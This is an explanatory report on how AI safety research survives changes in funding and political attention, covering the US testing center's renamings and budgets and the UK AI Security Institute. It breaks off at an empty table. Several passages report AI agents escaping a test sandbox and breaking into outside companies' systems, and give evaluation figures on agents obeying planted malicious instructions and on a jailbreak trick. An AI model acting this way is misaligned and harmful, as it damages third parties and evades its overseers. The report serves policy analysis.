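# How AI safety research agendas survive changes in government funding and political attention

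## Research agendas, who pays for them, and how political attention turns into money

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It covers alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people intend; evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves; interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model; and the prevention of misuse. Until 2023, private donors, universities and a few companies paid for most of it. That year the British and American governments each founded a public body to test advanced models. The British body is now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one, a unit of the Commerce Department, has had three names since, so this report calls it the US center. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names, and the American government gave priority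 to speed and to competition with China. In 2026 AI models under test broke into the computers of outside companies, and politicians turned their attention back to AI safety.

All of this took about three years, roughly the length of a British doctorate and less than most American ones. Research programs take longer, so a group that spends a year hiring, a year building its tools and two more getting results may find halfway through that the government has lost interest. Long before AI, people were asking what such a group keeps and loses, and why some programs survive a change of funder better than others.

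### What can survive

A research agenda is a set of linked questions and methods that a group of researchers pursues over several years. The question "How can people supervise a system that knows more than they do?" becomes part of an agenda when someone attaches a method to it, such as having a weak AI model supervise a stronger one and measuring how much goes wrong.

When funding or politics change, a field's questions, methods, people and organizations can each persist or disappear. An institute can close while its staff carry on elsewhere, or it can keep its budget and building but change its questions so much that little of the old agenda remains. A claim that a field "survived" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which of the four persisted.

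Interest in a research question can outlast the team set up to study it. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up a team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" first (Fortune, 2025), and took the team's methods to a rival, Anthropic. OpenAI broke up the team. In October 2026 OpenAI was still advertising for researchers to find ways for people to understand and oversee an AI's judgments, and Anthropic for researchers to keep models honest in fields where they surpass humans, according to the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (*성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*). Job advertisements are weak evidence of how much work gets done, but these do show that both companies were still interested in the question.

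### Who pays, and what they can take away

Governments fund AI safety research through their own testing bodies and through grants to universities. Only governments can supply a legal mandate and access to classified information about threats, and they can withdraw both along with the money.

Universities contribute less of their own money, but they control posts and doctoral places and lend research groups their name. They seldom end a program abruptly, and more often freeze hiring or let a contract run out.

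A handful of people at a foundation can decide to make a grant, which commonly lasts one to three years. Because no legislature has to vote, foundations can start funding work within weeks and stop as quickly. The sums matter because public budgets in this field are small. In August 2026 two former Google researchers were starting a nonprofit, Sampura Research, to build a combined human and AI "judge" of other AI systems. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reported that they had raised $6.5 million and had pledges of another $4.2 million. The total is slightly more than Congress gave the US center for all of 2026.

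AI companies pay salaries and computing bills. They also decide who may work with their unreleased models and what their staff may publish. They are hard to replace because a substitute funder (a foundation, another company or a government) can take over a salary but cannot provide access to the original company's unreleased models.

### How many people do this work

A public headcount from September 2025 puts the number of full-time AI safety workers at about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same source's figure for 2022 was 400, including 300 in technical work. A curve fitted to the years 2010 to 2025 shows technical staff growing by about 21% a year.

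The person who made the count used web searches and an AI research tool to list about 70 technical organizations and more than 40 others, then looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications and guessed intuitively how many staff each had. The growth curve gives each organization its present size from the day it was founded, so Google DeepMind contributes 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it had nothing like that number. This inflates the early years and flattens the curve, so the true growth rate was probably above 21%. But the list of organizations also grew between the two counts, so some of the rise from 400 to 1,100 comes from better counting.

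Most people who commented on the figures thought they were too low. The count covers employees of organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations. It misses university researchers who work on the same problems under another label, and much of the work in China. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years had risen with each revision, and inferred that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. Other errors inflated the count. One group appeared twice, and perhaps a quarter of the staff listed for a Cambridge institute with a broad remit worked on relevant topics.

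How low the figure looks depends on how AI safety is defined. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, an ordinary engineering problem that few of the listed organizations would consider part of their work. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), which also used a broad definition, counted publications up to 2019 and found marked growth from 2015. Either way, the field was growing well before governments set up institutes for it.

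The evidence for 2026 is indirect. LinkedIn reported that AI safety job openings had risen 91% in a year, according to Exame's *IA cria nova frente de trabalho* (2026), but LinkedIn's category includes people who check whether a chatbot leaks confidential data. Counting only AI companies, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that their safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Safety has not obviously gained ground within machine learning either. The number of authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025, according to Carnegie China research in Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. That is a 2.7-fold increase, while technical safety staff doubled.

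The list also shows roughly how exposed the field is to governments. It has 75 people at UK AISI, 50 at the European Union's AI Office and 10 at the US center, together about one in eight of the total. Government grants support others at universities, but the list does not count them separately. Even so, most people on it did not work for a government, so a change of administration could not dismiss them directly.

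### From an event to a result

In the United States, an alarming event leads to finished research only after several steps, and the process can stop at any of them. Politicians announce a response, the president signs an order or Congress passes a law, Congress appropriates money, and an agency hires staff or awards grants. The researchers then need time to find something out.

Announcements are quick and require no funding. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its own AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on model testing the same day, and that two days later two House members introduced one requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. A bill introduced on the day of a disclosure was already in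 preparation, and the disclosure provided the occasion to introduce it.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft AI law. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split the draft into eleven bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September eleven bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. Counting bills can mislead as a measure of political interest, since the number here resulted from the committee system.

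Congress authorizes programs and funds them in separate steps. An authorization permits a program to exist or sets a ceiling on its spending, and an appropriation provides the money for a year. Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year for the US center, which had received $10 million for 2026, and Obernolte thought it needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (CAISI was the center's name at the time). In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended at least $32 billion over three years for AI development and safeguards, but Congress did little about it, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

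Appropriations also come late. The 2026 fiscal year began on October 1, 2025, but by January 31 the spending package had still not passed both chambers in final form, and part of the government shut down. The wording of an appropriation also affects whether a program is guaranteed a minimum or only given a maximum. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a package with a minimum of $55 million for AI measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses the US center, and "up to" $10 million for the center itself.

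The same slow process can protect research. The Trump administration asked for the deepest science cuts since the Second World War, including a 40% cut to the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research. Congress rejected most of the cuts and gave the institutes a small increase. A president's budget is a request, so researchers who treat a proposed cut as final may leave a program that keeps its funding.

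The agency then has to hire people. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House in July 2026 that the experts the US center needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and that he hoped to attract them for limited "tours of duty". The Anthropic research post in Segye Ilbo's report paid $350,000 to $500,000, far above an ordinary federal salary. Grants to universities avoid the pay problem, but they are slow because an agency must publish a call, collect proposals and send them to reviewers before a professor can hire anyone. By the time the first results appear, the event that prompted the funding may be two or three years old, and the officials who announced the money may have left.

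### Why an order is easier to undo than a law

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It is fast because it needs no vote, but it can only direct agencies to use powers and money that Congress has already given them. The next president can cancel it with a signature. President Biden issued his order on AI, which started much of the federal safety work, on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of the new term. To repeal a statute, Congress must pass another one, with majorities in both houses and either the president's consent or enough votes to override a veto.

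Other executive actions are just as reversible. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take two of its models off the public market, then lifted the controls at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A statute is safer, but Congress can leave it unfunded, or give it an expiry date and then fail to agree on a renewal, as happened with a major surveillance law that same month.

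The legal basis of a program matters more to a research agenda's survival than the amount of money first announced. An executive order can start work within weeks, but only a statute and repeated appropriations make it hard for the next government to end that work.

### Two theories of why attention moves

Political scientists use the term "policy attention" for the time and priority that governments give a subject, and they have two well-known accounts of why it comes and goes.

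*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), a paper about the environment by the economist Anthony Downs, describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, only experts care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who also become confident that the problem can be solved. Next, people learn what a solution would cost, often to themselves. Interest then fades, and another issue takes its place. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals. Downs's account bears directly on research because he also argued that agencies and programs created at the peak often outlast the interest that created them, and that an issue that has been through the cycle tends to get more attention afterwards than it did before.

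Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that governments can attend to only a few issues at a time, so a small circle of officials, experts and interest groups runs each policy area for years with little change. Occasionally an issue acquires a new public image, outsiders get involved, other committees and agencies claim it, and policy changes a great deal in a short time. The new arrangement then becomes hard to change as well. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. Budgets fit it well, since most yearly changes are tiny and a few are enormous, with fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would predict.

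The two accounts imply different strategies for a research group. If Downs is right, the peak in attention will pass, and a group should use it to build something that can survive on less money. On Baumgartner and Jones's account, it matters most which agency is responsible for the subject once attention settles, because that agency and its view of the problem may shape policy for decades.

### The swings of 2023, 2025 and 2026

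Political attention to AI safety rose in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Biden signed his executive order on AI in October, and the first international summit on AI safety opened in Britain two days later.

Washington was as busy with AI as ever in 2025, but its view of the problem changed from a technology that might do harm to a race that the United States might lose. This shift is closer to what Baumgartner and Jones describe than to Downs's fading interest. At the end of the year, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and to consider withholding funds from states that kept them. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report opposition from both parties, including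 from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who objected that "an executive order can't block states".

Attention to safety was already returning before the incidents usually credited with reviving it. In early June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review before release. Lau and colleagues rank the order above any earlier federal intervention in the industry. It assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to devise the tests. The order thus treated safety as a matter of national security, and these agencies took the lead instead of the body founded in 2023 to do such testing.

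The July break-ins then provided real examples of the danger. During a test for which OpenAI had switched off safeguards, an agent running on two of the company's models escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and got into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Both accidents happened during evaluations, the kind of work that public money for AI safety largely pays for.

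Congress reacted most strongly in September, when a departing Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly that AI companies were building systems they would not be able to control. Hindustan Times reported in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* that dozens of members of both parties were soon promoting proposals, but it saw little sign that a law would follow. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and held a subcommittee hearing on September 30, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. But President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

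On October 22, governments and companies took websites offline to repair critical flaws that AI models had found in PHP, a programming language that a large share of the world's websites use. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that on October 24 the British government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million, and another £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats. The money was part of an annual budget due on October 28, and ministries negotiate budgets over months, so the summer's incidents are a likelier influence than the PHP flaws. The speed was also partly due to Britain's constitution, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally count on passing its own budget, which no American president can do.

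Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Many of them may have had electricity bills in mind, since the question combined AI with data centers and voters also passed more than 40 local measures against data centers. Incoming committee leaders resisted plans for a special House committee on AI because they wanted to keep their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In early December the main agreement between the White House and the AI companies was still an accord signed in September, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary.

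## The US government's AI testing center, 2023 to 2026

Congress has never passed a law establishing the US center. The Biden administration created it by executive action inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Trump administration has renamed it twice the same way. A program created this way is easy to abolish, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind it. Yet the center survived, and it has received $10 million in each of three fiscal years. In late 2026 it still worked with AI companies on testing, but it had lost its permanent director, its freedom to publish and much of its influence over what the government did about the models it tested.

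### An institute that depended on consent

Biden's order of October 30, 2023 directed NIST to write guidelines for testing advanced AI models, and within days the administration announced an AI Safety Institute to do the work. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the institute's original purposes as assessing AI risks, publishing safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and bringing outside groups together in a consortium. NIST develops measurements and standards and does not regulate anyone, so companies found it an acceptable home for the institute, but they also did not have to show the institute anything.

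The institute therefore relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test major new models before and after release. By the end of that year the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested one model from each company and published their findings. The institute also attracted well-known researchers such as Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI and became the institute's head of AI safety.

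Biden's order had set the policy behind these agreements, but the agreements were between the institute and the companies, and they did not lapse when Trump revoked the order.

### A new name and a new target

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Later that month, the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are new enough to their posts that an agency can dismiss them with little procedure. The institute was barely a year old and most of its employees were probationary, so it could have lost most of its staff in a general cut. Any young program runs this risk, whatever the new government thinks of its subject. NIST ultimately dismissed far fewer people than reported.

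On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that the center would help American companies innovate. The center's tasks changed less than the announcement suggested. Staff would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test whether models could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological or chemical weapon. The department also wanted the center to compare American and foreign systems, search foreign models for backdoors and other hidden malicious behavior, and resist what it considered excessive regulation by other governments.

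Other research questions did disappear. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it asked of consortium members, and had told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The new government's idea of national security included research on misuse by hostile states or terrorists, but not research on whether a model treats different groups unequally.

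The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center more work along these lines. The center was to work with developers to test advanced models for national security risks, look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in Chinese systems, and study how closely Chinese models followed the Communist Party's positions. The plan also made it a partner in a proposed Defense Department research program on interpretability, control of AI systems, and resistance to attack. These central topics of AI safety research had returned, although the administration avoided the term "AI safety."

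In the autumn of 2025 the center compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted in their working material. When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, and the American models with 8%. The staff had been working on better tests for planted instructions since January 2025, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute, and had tried them on an agent built on an Anthropic model. The method survived the center's change of name and purpose almost intact, and the staff were now using it to test Chinese models.

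Later reports covered two more Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the center has disclosed little about how it evaluates language models, which limits what outside researchers can learn from the results. The US government also has an interest in how these comparisons turn out because it is competing with China, which is a reason to make the methods public even if the measurements are sound.

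At a House hearing in January 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that the center had kept "many of the same functions" under both presidents and that it would be unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency. MeriTalk reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that Congress should make the center permanent, though he wanted it to concentrate on technical standards. That winter, the center appeared to have come through the change of government with little damage.

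### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director. The White House removed Burns after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had only then realized Burns had worked at Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over the following week.

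In May the department removed from its website a section about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Both events appear in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. (Transformer covers AI policy, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also pays for AI safety research.)

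The export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market that month showed how little influence the center had. Its staff seem to have tested one of the models days before the government acted, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the models could do. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a contest to sway the president among former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department formally imposed the controls, seems to have mattered less. In early July the White House started Gold Eagle, a program for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. NDTV noted that the Commerce Department was among the participants but the center was not.

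The order Trump signed in June put other agencies in charge of designing classified tests, but officials expected the center to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards that would follow.

Fall's resignation became public on July 21, the day OpenAI acknowledged that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman*. Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University whom the Senate had confirmed in May as head of NIST, became the center's acting director while continuing to lead NIST. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

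### "Super Intelligence" and the move toward the White House

On September 29 Trump signed an order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that the order directed the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications and in "non-statutory documents", as far as the law allows. A president cannot rename something that Congress has named in a statute, but no statute names the center, so it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years.

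The change in who supervised the center mattered more. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None of the four came from the Commerce Department.

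A week later the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the center to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. CNA's summary of the report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, says Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, around the time of the trouble over Burns. In November Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cited two former officials, unnamed because they feared repercussions for current staff, who said the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. On November 23 DiMolfetta's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026) reported that Clayton would also run the cyber director's office until the Senate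 acted on a nominee, Kirsten Davies. If the October plan still holds, one of the center's two new supervisors had changed within six weeks.

Critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that by treating model safety as a matter of national security, the administration was justifying secrecy and neglecting consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Supporters of the move expect officials close to the president to get more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

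The center had lost most of its independence before anyone proposed the move, though the fear for its independence is reasonable. The White House removed Burns and the administration stopped the reports while the center still answered to NIST, so being in the Commerce Department had not protected it. The argument about influence fits what happened in June, when the center had test results but other people had the president's attention. Nobody has announced new money or a written mandate to go with the move, and the White House can easily end an informal arrangement.

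### The money

The center's names and directors have changed far more than its appropriation.

| Fiscal year | Name | Appropriation | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI Safety Institute | $10 million | Elizabeth Kelly |
| 2025 | AI Safety Institute; from June 2025, Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million | Kelly, until February 2025 |
| 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | Collin Burns (four days in April), Chris Fall (April to July), Arvind Raman (acting) |
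| 2027 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | $27 million requested | Raman (acting) |

The explanatory statement attached to the 2026 appropriations act allows "up to $10,000,000" for work through the center, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Some accounts give the center's funding as $55 million, which is actually the minimum for AI work at NIST as a whole.

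NIST's own accounts confirm the smaller number. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* has a single line for all the agency's AI work, with $56 million and 93 positions in 2026. The administration asked Congress to add $16.05 million to that line to expand the center, plus $0.95 million for rising costs. These additions would bring the center's total to $27 million, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing. Without them, the total is $10 million, less than a fifth of NIST's AI funding.

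Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computer systems. Spread over two years, the loan brings the center's 2026 funding to about $15 million. UK AISI has nearly six times that total, or about eight times the center's appropriation alone.

Congress probably preserved the center's $10 million more out of habit than out of support for the center. For 2025 it extended existing science spending for the whole year instead of passing a new budget, so nobody had to defend the AI Safety Institute by name when it was most vulnerable. The commerce and science bill for 2026 passed in mid-January, in a package with two other spending bills, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. It barred agencies from cutting or redirecting money for listed programs without the committees' consent. But the same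 habit has kept funding flat while the models to be tested have become more numerous and far more capable.

The administration's 2027 budget request is hard to reconcile with its treatment of the center. In April 2026 it proposed cutting NIST's budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, and AI was the only research area there for which it requested more money. The increase for the center included $5 million for "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models", but two months later the administration stopped the center from publishing them. The budget office, the Commerce Department and the president's advisers evidently did not share one policy toward the center, and a researcher there that spring could have found good evidence for either optimism or alarm.

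### What the center kept and what it lost

Two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer in July that it was still evaluating advanced models and doing research, as it had under Biden. Christiano was still head of AI safety, though the Associated Press reported in November that other staff had left. The center was working with more companies than had signed up under Biden, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI.

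One project has lasted through all three names. In February 2025, the month Kelly left, the AI Safety Institute and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, announced a research partnership. Its first product appeared on October 28, 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests. The government chose chemistry, and Scale had experts write the questions, which remain secret so that developers cannot train their models on them.

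Scale ran about 30 models on the test. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Models usually answered even after recognizing that a question could serve a harmful purpose, although the researchers had expected them to refuse when the danger was high and the benefit low. The plan produced this substantive finding about safeguards despite two name changes and several changes of leadership. It took 20 months, much longer than Burns and Fall together served as director.

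Scale published the benchmark and its staff explained it to the press. A company that works with the center can evidently still make results public when the center does not. This is a poor replacement for government reports, because a company chooses what to release and may hope to sell tests to the same government. Scale told FedScoop that it could build similar benchmarks in any field that officials cared about.

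The halt to publication has hurt the wider field more than the center's own projects. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely agents behave. Older tests check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss serious mistakes made along the way. A public laboratory with access to unreleased models could help establish a standard method, but only if other researchers can see and criticize its work. The halt probably also makes hiring harder, since researchers who accept a lower salary to work there must also give up a public record of their work.

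Loss of influence is harder to measure. Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US center. The US center may have reported problems privately or in classified form, but the comparison suggests that the companies gained less from its tests, or at least could disclose less about them.

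Others have begun to fill part of the gap. On November 10 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched the first state-run AI testing program, with more than 80 scientists and a center at Binghamton University. But the program can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. AI companies also hire outside evaluators, but can restrict their access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology-focused civil rights group, asked what role remains for government testing if companies choose their own examiners. One role is testing that draws on classified information about weapons and foreign threats, which neither a state university nor a private firm could easily do.

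### The bills to put the center into law

Congress has been trying to establish the center in law since 2024, when a Senate committee approved the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. That bill never became law, and the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) reused its title in February. Obernolte's H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has advanced furthest since then, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25.

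House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish the testing center within NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, although that whole section of the bill would expire five years after enactment. The director would have a right to take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send findings straight to the National Security Council. The center could hire up to 15 experts on special salaries capped at the vice president's pay, which is less than the $350,000 minimum Anthropic offered for a comparable researcher. The center would have no power to regulate. Its agreements with companies would remain voluntary, and it could not publish a company's information without that company's consent.

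The draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in early June would have authorized $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. H.R. 9363 has a fifth of that, and accounts differ on why. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte offered a $100 million amendment in committee and then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer's sources said that a procedural rule had blocked such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Under that rule, a bill may not authorize more for an agency than the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million for the center.

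Roll Call covered the session itself, so its account of whether the amendment came up is probably the right one. The ceiling would still explain why the amendment went no further. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want one that would "undermine future progress on the bill", as exceeding the ceiling might have done. Appropriators would also have had to provide the money, and they had not exceeded $10 million in three years.

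A statute would make the center much harder to abolish, and a president could no longer rename it by order. But the bill does little to prevent the kinds of losses that hurt the center most in 2026. The director would decide what to publish. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director through the head of NIST, and the bill wouldn't prevent the White House from forcing out another director after four days. The bill also permits a study of moving the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency. Some members of the committee have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Departments, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting business could conflict with testing for danger.

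Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a floor vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January must start again. The new Democratic majority may be willing to spend more. FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, told colleagues in June that she would have voted for the $100 million.

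By then members of Congress may prefer a different tester. On November 10 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before companies release them. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules. Developers would have to hand over their models and the results of their own safety tests, and in most cases could not release a model until they had acted on the reviewers' recommendations. The center has never had the power to impose either requirement.

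## The UK AI Security Institute and the international AI summits

UK AISI has no firmer legal foundation than the US center. British ministers set it up by announcement, and their successors have renamed it, narrowed its scope and moved it to a different part of government. But its funding and staff have grown under three prime ministers from two parties, and it still publishes its findings. The lack of a statute therefore cannot by itself explain the US center's troubles.

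### From taskforce to institute

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the institute to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. The taskforce had an initial £100 million and three jobs: researching AI safety, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. In November, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the research team into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The other two jobs went to policy officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also housed the institute.

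Under DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the new institute would not regulate companies, certify models as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them. It would depend on companies' promises to let the government test their systems. DSIT committed to funding the institute each year at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

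Some companies were slow to cooperate. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in May 2024 a House of Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused access. Labour won the election that July and kept both the institute and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth.

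### The renaming

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. In DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", and that its work did not center on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias.

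The 2023 documents partly contradict this. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The institute's founding paper made "societal impacts" one of four areas for testing, and included biased outputs and systemic discrimination there. By February 2024 the institute had recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts.

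Kyle's claim about emphasis was better supported. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the Bletchley summit would focus on misuse and loss of control, and the institute grew out of the same effort. Bias was officially part of the institute's work, though probably never the largest part.

The meaning of "security" also changed. In the founding paper, "AI safety" covered all kinds of harm, while "AI security" meant protecting AI systems from attack or theft. Under those definitions, the renamed institute would have had a much smaller job. Kyle instead used "security" to mean national security and protection from crime, which covered most of what the staff already did. Research on loss of control fits that meaning less well. Kyle defended it separately in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, citing a warning by an international panel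 of scientists that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

Kyle also told Parliament that other parts of his department would deal with bias through a grant competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that organizations use AI responsibly. A new prime minister dissolved the department in July 2026.

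### The research agendas compared

The institute published its first agenda under the new name on May 6, 2025, according to techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade association. The agenda included most of the plans from 2023.

| Area | Plans in November 2023 | Agenda of May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
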